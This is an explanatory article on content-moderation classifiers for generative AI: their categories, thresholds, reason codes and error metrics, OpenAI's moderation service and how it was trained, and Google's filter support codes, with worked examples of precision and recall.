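# Content-safety moderation classifiers for generative AI: categories, reason codes and error rates

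## How a moderation classifier decides, and how its errors are counted

A moderation classifier is an automated system that assigns content to policy categories, such as violence or self-harm, usually with a score for each, so that a service can allow, flag, block or reroute the content. Companies that offer generative AI use these classifiers to check what people send to the main model and what it produces. Some are small networks that only classify content, while others are guard models, which are language models that a developer has trained or prompted to read a message and return a verdict.

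Any moderation classifier will sometimes stop permitted content (a false positive) and sometimes let prohibited content through (a false negative). Companies publish figures on both but seldom calculate them on the same basis. Even when the error rate is low, most of the people the classifier stops may have done nothing wrong.

### One request, from input to action

OpenAI's developer guide *How to use the moderation API* includes the test sentence "I would kill for a cup of coffe", followed by a question about where to get one nearby. The request is harmless but contains the word "kill", so it is a good example to follow through a moderation system.

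The application first sends the sentence to a classifier for an input check, either before the main model receives it or while the model is generating an answer. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a scheme in which this check always runs beforehand. If the check flags a request, the request never reaches the model, and the customer's software gets an error code instead.

If the coffee sentence passes, the model writes its answer, and a classifier can check that too, since a harmless-looking prompt sometimes produces a harmful answer. The service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* returns its output scores only once the whole answer exists. By then, an application that shows the answer word by word, as many chat products do, has already displayed it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers that can stop an answer partway. Its *Refusals and fallback* instructs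 developers to discard the partial answer.

OpenAI lets the developer decide what follows a positive result, and describes its scores as signals for the developer's own policy, not as automatic blocks. The developer can block the exchange, or let it continue and flag it in a log or to a human reviewer. Another option, called fallback, sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic switches models automatically in its own apps, but API customers have to turn the feature on. After one switch, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so a single false positive may affect more than one answer. Repeated flags can also lead a service to act against the whole account, up to suspending it.

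Classifiers also sometimes fail to produce a result. OpenAI then returns an error instead of scores, and Mistral AI lets customers choose to block requests when the check fails. With that setting, a request can be blocked for reasons unrelated to its content.

A model refusal differs from a classifier block in that the generating model itself declines to answer. Users may not see the difference, and it isn't always obvious in the data. When an image model on Google Cloud refuses, it usually replies with a sentence of text and the finish reason STOP, which ordinary answers also have, whereas a safety filter's block has its own finish reason. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* includes both classifier blocks and the model's own refusals among its types of refusal. The model's own refusals arrive as normal text, while a classifier block arrives as a successful response with a special stop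 reason, so a developer who monitors only failed requests will miss it.

Outside researchers have a harder time counting refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) had to compile lists of stock refusal phrases and search the answers for them, because GPT-4.1 refused only in ordinary prose, while GPT-5 also returned flags or error codes. One common reason for refusing was that the text was too long to repeat, which is not a safety decision. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, so one exchange can be counted as both a refusal and a flag.

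### Categories, scores and thresholds

A category is a named kind of content the classifier looks for; OpenAI's service has thirteen. The score, often a number between 0 and 1, expresses the classifier's confidence that the content belongs to the category. The threshold is the score above which the system acts.

Suppose the coffee sentence scores 0.3 for violence (an invented figure). The classifier allows it if the threshold is 0.5 and blocks it if the threshold is 0.2. The lower threshold will also catch some veiled threats that score 0.3, and no threshold can separate two messages with the same score. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on public collections of email in *ConformalGuard*. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, a stricter cut-off for flagging lowered the share of legitimate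 messages wrongly flagged from 4.0% to 0.8%. It also lowered the share of bad messages caught from 93.8% to 87.5%, which means that misses roughly doubled. Whether the stricter cut-off is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Mistral AI's customers set a threshold for each category, and setting it to 1 turns the category off. Two companies can therefore run the same classifier with quite different error rates, so a published rate means little unless the threshold is also reported.

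A guard model that reasons in text before its verdict tends to give scores very close to zero or one, which leaves little room to adjust its decision threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at zero or one, and when the researchers allowed only 1% of harmless content to trigger it, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a 1% false positive rate a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe text without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Services that handle millions of harmless requests need a false positive rate of about 1% or lower, so recall at that rate is more useful to them than overall accuracy.

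A score of 0.9 can correspond to less than a 90% chance of a violation. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. All six were overconfident, meaning that their confidence was higher than their accuracy. Rescaling each model's scores by a single fitted constant reduced this gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The rescaling changed no decisions because every item kept its rank and stayed on the same side of the decision threshold.

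### What a reason code has to carry

A reason code is a standard machine-readable label that identifies which rule or category caused a moderation decision. It may be a word or a number, as in Google's cloud filters. Anthropic returns a category name and a one-sentence explanation. It warns developers that the explanation's wording can change, so software should rely on the category. For some blocks, both the category and the explanation are permanently empty.

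Besides the label, an auditor needs a record of the rule applied, the piece of content, and whether that content came from the user or the model. The record must also include the classifier's version, because suppliers replace the underlying model. OpenAI plans continuous upgrades and tells customers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration, so a score of 0.7 in March may not mean the same as 0.7 in June. The auditor also needs the score, to compare with the threshold and tell close decisions from clear ones. The record must include the action taken, because the same code can lead to a logged flag or a suspended account, and the time, to show which version of the policy was in force.

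Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, offers a general test for such records. A record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see the limits of what the record establishes, re-derive the decision (or see why nobody can) and challenge it. Much of this cannot be checked automatically. Brandes damaged three synthetic records in 164 ways and ran them through an existing format check, which caught only missing sections. It accepted a record whose rule, scope and route of challenge were all blank. Stricter checks can require that a field be filled in, but they cannot distinguish a specific answer from a formula that would fit any case, and a false record in the right form passes all of them. A record of a wrong decision can still be sufficient, and a reviewer can use it to find the mistake.

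An appeal needs a reason that the affected person can understand and contest. "The system read 'kill' in your first sentence as a threat" gives the coffee drinker something to dispute, unlike "Violence, 0.3". *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes language models that explain policy violations to each user in plain language. That would help only if the explanation is the actual cause of the block. A model could easily supply a plausible reason that played no part in it, and the record would then fail Brandes's requirement of truth.

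Legislators have begun to require reasons for moderation decisions, notably in the EU's Digital Services Act, but American lending has longer experience with such requirements. The *Reason Codes Glossary* from VantageScore, a credit-scoring company, defines a reason code as a two-digit number for a factor that affects a credit score. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The lender must state specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or that the applicant's score was too low.

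Under the official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. If one factor triggers an automatic denial, the lender must name it. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The sample letters in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include a checklist of common reasons, but ticking the nearest one does not satisfy the rule if it is not the actual reason. For example, a lender that looks only at bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

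A CFPB circular applied this last point to lenders that use AI. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025), but the regulation and its commentary remain. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 concerned disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*.

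"This content violates our policies" would fail the lending standard because it amounts to the same answer as "internal standards". A bare category name is harder to judge because it identifies the rule but not what in the message triggered the classifier, and the trigger is closer to what the credit rules mean by a factor. A lender with a scorecard can find the factors by looking for the items on which the applicant fell furthest below average. This method doesn't carry over to a neural network that reads a whole sentence at once, because it has no such list of items. Even in lending, the codes sometimes confused lenders themselves, according to VantageScore research reported in the Los Angeles Times' *New website may help explain reasons for low credit score* (2014).

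### Counting the errors

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

The usual measures all come from these cells. They differ mainly in what they divide by.

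| Measure | Calculation | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ all permitted requests | 0.5% |
| False negative rate | misses ÷ all harmful requests | 10% |
| Recall | catches ÷ all harmful requests | 90% |
| Precision | catches ÷ all flags | about 15% |
| Flag rate | all flags ÷ all requests | about 0.6% |

So about 85% of the requests this system blocks should have been allowed, although it correctly allows 99.5% of permitted requests. Permitted requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the 0.5% of permitted requests it blocks outnumber the 90% of harmful requests it catches. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because the classifier is right 99.5% of the time, while one that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

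*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the general formula. If π is the base rate, meaning the share of requests that are harmful, then

precision = (π × recall) ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

The same classifier has 99.4% precision on a test set that is half harmful, as many benchmarks are. Both figures are correct, but only the one for live traffic reflects what a service's users will experience. To reach even 50% precision on the traffic above without losing recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.09%. Alternatively, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests running the check only at high-value decision points. Attacks may make up a larger share of the traffic there, and precision rises with the base rate.

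Each threshold gives one pair of values for precision and recall. Plotting the pairs for all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under this precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes it in one number. A perfect classifier scores 1. Random guessing scores about the base rate, which is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.001 on the traffic in the example. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing that summaries based on precision change with the base rate, while those based on the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, do not. AUPRC figures are therefore not comparable between test sets with different shares of harmful content. AUPRC also includes thresholds that no service would use.

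Hu's results show how much a single summary number can conceal. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones, among them a statement that disabled children should not attend public schools, which contains no slur. Hu compares moderators by expected cost:

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × false negative rate,

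where λ is the number of false positives that one miss is worth. Take OLMo and a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which wrongly flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. If 5% of the content is harmful and both errors weigh the same, OLMo costs 0.12 and Qwen 0.18, so the model that misses half of everything harmful is the better buy. If a miss is ten times as bad, OLMo costs 0.36 and Qwen 0.22. The choice turns on a value judgment about λ, and no benchmark can supply it.

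### Flags, appeals and whose labels count

Companies often publish a flag rate, the share of content a classifier flags, because they can compute it without judging whether each flag was correct. A low flag rate limits the rate of wrongful blocks, since wrong flags cannot outnumber all flags. It doesn't show that the classifier catches what it should, because a broken classifier that flags nothing would also have a low flag rate.

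The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the service reverses, and it depends heavily on who appeals. In the earlier example with 5,895 flags, if 200 of the wrongly flagged people and 100 of the rightly flagged appealed, and reviewers decided every case correctly, the overturn rate would be 67%. If only 20 of the wrongly flagged appealed, perhaps because the block looked like a glitch, it would drop to 17%. The classifier and its false positive rate of 0.5% are the same in both cases. Nobody appeals a miss, so the overturn rate gives no information about false negatives.

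Misses are the hardest errors to count in live traffic. In the example, the system let through 994,105 requests, of which 100 were misses, so an auditor who read 10,000 of the requests let through at random would expect to find about one. Most published recall figures therefore come from pre-labelled test sets.

Those labels are not always reliable. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that when several language models labeled BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. In *CourtGuard* (2026), human auditors reversed 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat. They changed a label only when all three auditors agreed, but they were reviewing cases where their own system had already disagreed with the label, and they could see its argument.

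Some developers attribute many of their models' apparent errors to mislabelled benchmarks. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers reviewed 1,420 of their guard model's apparent failures and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmark, which had marked harmless jokes and obvious hyperbole as harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of its model's apparent false positives were prompts about violence or poisoning that the benchmark had wrongly marked safe. Both teams may well be right, but each was judging its own product, and HaloGuard's reviewers used HaloGuard's own rules. Apparent errors can also arise because a model's policy differs from the benchmark's. Hu found that ShieldGemma, a guard model whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items, many of which fell outside its policy.

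Some content has no correct label that better annotation could recover. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied sexism detection in Arabic comments, where the label was the majority choice of three annotators. On the contested comments, the models disagreed with that label 30% to 45% of the time, and a randomly chosen annotator disagreed with it a third of the time.

When harms are rare, labels have a very large effect on measured precision and recall. If a second group of labellers judged 1,000 of the 4,995 wrongly flagged items in the example to be harmful, precision would rise from 15% to 32% and recall from 90% to 95%, with no change to the classifier.

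## OpenAI's moderation service and its thirteen scored categories

OpenAI has offered developers a free moderation service since 2022. A developer submits text, an image or both, and the service returns a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories. OpenAI built the current model, omni-moderation, on its general-purpose model GPT-4o and released it in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), Grammarly uses the service as one of the safeguards on its writing assistant, and the audio company ElevenLabs uses it alongside its own tools to scan generated content.

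### Where one category ends and the next begins

| Category | Content it covers | Works on images |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards anyone | No |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | No |
| hate | Hatred based on a protected trait, such as race, religion or disability | No |
| hate/threatening | Hate that includes violence or serious harm to the group | No |
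| illicit | Advice or instructions for wrongdoing | No |
| illicit/violent | Illicit content that involves violence or getting a weapon | No |
| self-harm | Content that promotes or depicts suicide, cutting or eating disorders | Yes |
| self-harm/intent | A speaker's statement that they are harming themselves or intend to | Yes |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement to self-harm, or advice on how to do it | Yes |
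| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | Yes |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes anyone under 18 | No |
| violence | Death, violence or physical injury | Yes |
| violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | Yes |

Hate differs from harassment in its target. Abuse of a religious group is hate, but the same abuse of chess players (OpenAI's example) is harassment because chess players aren't a protected group.

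The self-harm intent category covers statements in which speakers reveal their own intent to harm themselves, such as "I'm going to hurt myself tonight." An app might respond to these with a crisis line. The self-harm instructions category covers advice on how to self-harm, which an app would more likely block. It also covers encouragement to self-harm, even when it doesn't explain how.

OpenAI's example of illicit content, "how to shoplift", is a question or search term that contains no instructions, so the category seems to cover requests for advice as well as the advice itself. OpenAI's pages define illicit/violent differently. The main guide defines it as a subset of illicit content, but the API reference, *Moderations*, also includes advice on obtaining any weapon. Read literally, this would include an explanation of how to buy a hunting rifle legally.

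Only six categories work on images. If a developer submits an image without text, the other seven should score 0, so a racist slogan in a picture gets a 0 for hate. The gap matters most for sexual/minors, where a 0 on an image means that the service did not check for such content. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* says that the service is no substitute for dedicated detection of child sexual abuse material. It recommends tools that compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and classifiers made to find new ones. OpenAI also tells developers not to send suspected abuse material to omni-moderation. Since November 16, 2026, approved organizations have been able to use a separate image classifier, with separate signals for potential abuse material and potential AI-generated abuse material.

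### What the output tells an auditor

OpenAI documents the full output for one frame from a war film. The service scores the frame 0.860 for violence and 0.377 for graphic violence, and flags only the first. The overall flag is positive because one flagged category is enough.

This flag is correct by OpenAI's definition because the frame depicts violence. A film site would still want to show the picture, but a children's app might not. A flag therefore means that a kind of content is present. Whether it counts as a false positive depends on the application's policy.

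For each category, the output also lists the type of input that the score applies to. For the war film, this list contains "image" for the six categories that work on images and is empty for the other seven. Harassment is a text-only category, and according to the guide such categories return 0 for an image, but its score is 0.0012. That is too small to affect any decision, but it means an auditor should use the list of input types, not a score of exactly 0, to tell whether the service checked a category.

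These fields show an auditor which categories fired, how strongly, and whether the score is based on text or an image. The output includes no written explanation or highlighted passage, so the coffee drinker would not learn from it that the word "kill" had caused a flag.

An auditor can partly make up for this by removing words and watching how the score changes. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI researchers did something similar with an early version of the classifier. They cut words from flagged training examples until the score fell below 0.8, which shortened the average example from 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of the fragments they identified this way were unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation marks that had somehow contributed to the score.

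The output doesn't include the threshold for each flag either, and OpenAI does not publish it. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported an image that the service had flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. The war-film frame was not flagged for graphic violence, although its score in that category was higher than 0.35. If both results came from the same version of the model, the two categories have different thresholds, and the one for violence is well below 0.5. Another developer in the thread asked OpenAI to return the threshold with each result.

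A low threshold may be reasonable where missing a violation would do serious harm. OpenAI said in 2024 that the new model's scores reflect the probability of a violation more accurately than before. If the scores are accurate probabilities, about two thirds of the items flagged with a score of 0.35 would be harmless. A developer who acts on the flag alone accepts these false positives without knowing how common they are.

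The log may not identify the model version. The documented response gives the model's name as "omni-moderation-latest", a label that OpenAI can attach to a new model at any time. OpenAI also accepts requests for a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which is better for anyone who may have to explain a decision later.

### How OpenAI trained the classifier

Markov and colleagues' account of the training is still the fullest, and it describes a text-only model with eight categories. OpenAI seems to still use this method, since its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), published in June, lists the same elements for the current model: real-world data with identifying details removed, active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples.

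The main difficulty was that harmful content is rare. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 96.6% was safe, 0.09% concerned self-harm and 0.03% was hate with threats. At those rates, 10,000 random messages would include about nine concerning self-harm and three hateful threats, too few to train on.

Active learning uses the current model to help choose what people label next. OpenAI's team scored a large random sample of traffic and then picked messages in three ways. They took some at random to keep the data representative. They took others with high scores, which were probably harmful. The rest had scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain and a human label would presumably improve it the most. Annotators labelled the selection, and the team retrained the model and repeated the process.

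To compare active learning with random sampling, the researchers started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 messages from 500,000. About 40% of the messages chosen by active learning contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Hateful threats were 22 times as common in the active-learning selection. The model trained on that selection also performed better in every category.

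Simple agreement between annotators and auditors was a poor measure of label quality because nearly all the items were harmless. The auditors therefore checked each category separately, reviewing ten items that annotators had labelled harmful to find false positives and ten that the model considered probably harmful to find false negatives. The team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. Where a model disagreed with the human label, auditors reviewed a sample of the disputed items. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, annotators relabelled the whole disputed set.

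For the rarest categories, the team generated examples with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. In one prompt, they requested a forum post about a teenager's self-harm, specified the narrator and time, required a particular word and banned the phrase "self-harm". The ban presumably kept the classifier from learning to look only for that phrase. The classifier's performance fell when the team added a large amount of synthetic text without checking the labels.

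Adding real traffic to the training data made the biggest difference. On a test set of OpenAI's own traffic, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised it to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled messages from real traffic then raised it to 0.621. Outside developers who train only on public data may see similarly poor results, and they have no comparable supply of traffic to train on.

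### What the accuracy figures measure

OpenAI gives an AUPRC for each category in its June 2026 document. The table shows these figures next to those that Markov and colleagues reported for the 2022 model on public data.

| Category | AUPRC, 2022 model | AUPRC, current model |
|---|---|---|
| sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| sexual/minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
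| harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| self-harm/intent | – | 0.826 |
| violence/graphic | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| illicit | – | 0.747 |
| illicit/violent | – | 0.725 |
| hate/threatening | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| self-harm/instructions | – | 0.673 |
| harassment/threatening | – | 0.637 |

The current model does best on sexual content and worst on threatening harassment. Compared with the 2022 model, its scores rose most for harassment and graphic violence and fell slightly for sexual content and both hate categories. The comparison is only approximate. OpenAI cites the same public dataset in both documents, but that dataset originally had labels for only eight categories, and OpenAI does not explain how it labelled test items for the other five. The dataset is also small, with 1,680 English samples in the copy on Hugging Face (*mmathys/openai-moderation-api-evaluation*). The rarer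 categories probably have few positive examples, so small differences between scores may not mean much.

OpenAI ran these tests in September 2024, when it released the model, so they cover no newer datasets. They also cover only text, although the main novelty of the release was the ability to classify images.

For a developer, the most serious omission is the false positive rate at the threshold where the service raises a flag. In OpenAI's 2022 traffic figures, about 0.17% of random messages were hateful and 0.03% were hateful threats. If the classifier caught 90% of each and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else (both invented rates), only about 13% of its hate flags and 3% of its hateful-threat flags would be correct. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, those shares would rise to about 61% and 21%. A developer can't tell from the published AUPRC which of these cases is closer to the truth.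 Outside researchers have also tested the service, and a later section covers their results.

The figures for other languages are even harder to interpret. In a test of 40 languages, OpenAI found that the 2024 model scored 42% better than its predecessor overall and improved in 98% of the languages, or all but one. The score rose more than sixfold in Telugu and more than fivefold in Bengali. Gains this large suggest that the old model was close to useless in those languages, so they are weak evidence of how good the new one is. The test set is internal, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

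OpenAI's baseline in 2022 was Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored comments for toxicity since 2017. OpenAI's model scored higher on the test set labelled with OpenAI's categories, including hate (0.797 against 0.691) and violence (0.737 against 0.520). Perspective scored higher on four of five labels in Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments, including threats (0.749 against 0.614). Markov and colleagues attributed this to differing definitions, since each classifier tends to do well on data labelled under its own rules. OpenAI's model also beat Perspective on hate in two outside datasets, which is better evidence because neither company had written the labels. The June 2026 document mentions the comparison but contains only OpenAI's own scores.

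### Identity terms

Early versions of OpenAI's classifier rated "black women" as hateful with high confidence. They could also rate "all immigrants" as hateful, an error Markov and colleagues traced to the training data. "All immigrants" appeared in 21 examples, 17 of them hateful, so the model had learned to react to the people named rather than to what the sentence said about them.

To teach the model that neither an insult nor the name of a group is hateful by itself, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the blank with either a group of people or an object. They labeled the sentence hateful when the subject was "Latino" and safe when it was "black blanket". After the team added 69,000 synthetic examples, the average AUPRC on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

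That is a real improvement in detecting hate, but it does not measure how much bias remains. AUPRC covers all kinds of content at once, so it can rise while harmless messages about one group are still flagged too often. The starting score was also low because the model had been trained only on public data. Labelled messages from real traffic later raised the score to 0.843. The researchers reported that the bias persisted, and that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score.

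In the 2026 document, OpenAI repeats the rise from 0.417 to 0.551, attributes the figures to an earlier version, and warns that its models may still be biased. It gives no bias measurement for the current model. The obvious one would be the false positive rate on harmless sentences that differ only in the group they name.

### Scores that arrive with an answer

Before June 4, 2026, developers had to send a separate request to get moderation scores. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, they have been able to add a setting to an ordinary request for an answer, and the response includes one set of scores for the input and another for the output. This saves a step and makes it easier to see whether the user or the model introduced the flagged content.

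The model has already processed the message by the time the input scores arrive, however, so they can't be used to screen it first. When developers raised this in the forum thread *New feature*, a reply that appears to be from OpenAI staff recommended checking input with the standalone service first. If the model uses outside tools, the new option checks what the model sends to a tool and what comes back, but not the tool's name or description.

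A refusal can itself trigger a flag, so the output scores need careful interpretation. In OpenAI's sample request, the model has to refuse to give weapon instructions and suggest something safer. An app that automatically hides flagged answers might hide that refusal and leave the user with no explanation. A company that counts all flagged answers as harmful would also overstate how often its model gives harmful ones. It could avoid this by recording whether each flagged answer was a refusal.

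OpenAI blocks some requests under its own policies, so low scores don't guarantee that it will accept a request. Since June 23, 2026, it has shown developers these blocks on a dashboard, grouped by end user. It also has separate monitors for biology, which the thirteen categories don't cover.

### When the model changes

OpenAI said in 2024 that scores would be much more consistent across future moderation models, but it still warns in its guide that policies based on scores may need recalibration after an upgrade. Developers who used the older text-moderation models had to upgrade. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in April 2025 that it would shut those models down on October 27. The replacement added the two illicit categories, so an app that blocked whatever the service flagged could have started blocking new kinds of messages without any change to its code.

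To recalibrate, a developer can label a sample of its own traffic, score it with both versions and choose new thresholds that keep error rates acceptable. The developer has to do this while the old version still runs. Using a dated model name protects against unannounced changes, but only until OpenAI retires that model.

Perspective is an example of a classifier whose scores changed without a version name to mark the change. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes. They cite a 2023 test in which researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%.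 The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, although the language models had not changed.

Jigsaw will shut down all versions of Perspective after December 31, 2026, and will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the decision to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare other classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but not on new ones.

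## Numbered codes and severity levels in Google's and Microsoft's cloud filters

Google and Microsoft both filter the inputs and outputs of the generative models on their cloud platforms. To report a block, Google's image services return an eight-digit number that stands for a category, while Microsoft's Azure returns a severity level for each of four categories.

### Google's support codes

When a safety filter blocks an image request, the developer may receive a number that Google calls a support code, and can look it up in a public table. Google Cloud lists these codes for its Gemini image models:

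| Category | Code for prompts | Code for images |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 58061214 | 17301594 |
| Celebrity | 29310472 | 15236754 |
| Hate | 57734940 | 22137204 |
| Violence | 61493863 | 56562880 |
| Sexual | 90789179 | 63429089, 43188360 |
| Prohibited content | 89371032 | 49114662, 72817394 |
| Other | 42876398 | 29578790, 74803281 |
| Dangerous content | 62263041 | – |
| Personal information | 92201652 | – |
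| Toxic | 78610348 | – |
| Vulgar | 32635315 | – |
| People/face | – | 39322892 |
| Celebrity or child | 64151117 | 64151117 |

For the first seven categories, the number also shows whether the filter flagged the prompt or an image. Three of these categories have two image codes each, and Google doesn't explain how the two differ.

Some codes indicate a missing permission rather than harmful content. Google's child code applies when a request involves children but its settings or the customer's account don't allow them, so a prompt for a family picnic could trigger it. For Veo, its video model, Google lists child safety under prohibited content instead. An auditor who counted every child code as an attempt to make abuse material would greatly overcount those attempts.

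The same code can also mean different things in different products, so a log needs to include the product name with the code. Code 63429089 means sexual content in the image table and prohibited content in Veo's. Code 64151117 means "celebrity or child" in the image table and a general safety violation in Veo's.

"Output" in Google's image table seems to cover any image, so a code can't show whether the user or the model supplied it. The table describes 15236754 as the code for a celebrity in an output image, but Google's sample message for Veo attaches it to a picture that the user uploaded. *Vertex edit_image failing with "Responsible AI practices" error message* describes a developer's attempt to put a picture on a generated background. The resulting error concerned the input image but came with four codes that the table assigns to output.

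### Blocked prompts, blocked images and refusals

Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* gives the fullest account of what the filters return to developers. Google scheduled Imagen, an older image generator, for shutdown as early as August 17, 2026, according to its *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*. The Gemini models that replace Imagen use the same codes but report blocks differently.

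| Event | Imagen | Gemini image models |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks the prompt | Error 400, in some versions with a support code | A block reason in the prompt feedback |
| A filter blocks an image | The image is missing, with a message or code in its place if the setting for reasons is on | A finish reason such as IMAGE_SAFETY or IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT |
| The model itself declines | – | Usually a text reply with the finish reason STOP |

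If an Imagen customer requested four images and the filter blocked two, the customer would get the other two with no explanation unless the setting that returns reasons was on. According to Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, it is on by default. The usage guidelines imply that it is off by default, so a developer had to set it explicitly to be sure.

Customers could also ask Imagen for twelve scores for each prompt, on subjects such as weapons, drugs and politics, and for scores for each image that passed its filters. Imagen did not return scores for blocked images. Google provided a score for health, which it did not filter on, but withheld the scores for some of its more sensitive filters.

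Google's text filters report much more. One sample response in Google's *Safety and content filters* shows an answer blocked for dangerous content, with a probability score (how likely it is to be harmful) of 0.95 and a severity score (how harmful it is) of 0.43. The response includes both scores for all four adjustable categories and marks the one that caused the block. Google doesn't update these filters for a model version it has already released, so the model version in a log also identifies the filter. An auditor who sees OpenAI's label "omni-moderation-latest" in a log can't be sure which version of the filter was used.

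Another of Google's samples shows that the same prompt can produce different outcomes. The prompt asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The model has instructions to be as mean as possible, and all four filters are at their strictest setting. In one sample output, the harassment filter blocks the answer with a probability score of 0.46. In another, from the same model, the score is 0.0003 and the answer passes. Google may have recorded the two at different times, but some variation is expected because the filter checks the answer, which the model writes afresh each time. The block also looks like a false positive, since Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual and the insults are meant for the universe.

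### What Google's customers can adjust

For text, customers can set a threshold for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. They can't adjust the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. The four adjustable filters are off by default in Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. They check only the model's answers, according to Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)*. A separate classifier can block prompts that try to get around the model's safeguards, but it is also off by default.

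A customer who leaves Google's adjustable filters off gets no scores. Another setting stops the blocking and keeps the scores, but Google doesn't offer it to every customer.

Imagen's customers could choose among three filter levels and decide whether the model could depict people of all ages, only adults or nobody. Google's *GenerateContentResponse* describes a field for images from Gemini 2.0 that records when a filter detected a minor and overrode the lower threshold the customer had set.

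Turning the filters off doesn't stop the model from refusing. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, TKR_Josh reported that a Gemini image model kept giving stock replies such as "Sorry, I am unable to help you with that" even with every adjustable filter off. These replies look like model refusals, which no filter setting would change. The finish reason would help confirm whether they were, but TKR_Josh didn't mention it.

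### The John Smith prompt

mkcoder, in *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, described a puzzling block on Google's developer forum. The prompt asked for a close-up of "John Smith's determined face", with short brown hair and a sharp suit. Imagen returned no pictures and the code 29310472, which stands for a celebrity in the prompt. This is one user's report, and nobody in the thread established the cause.

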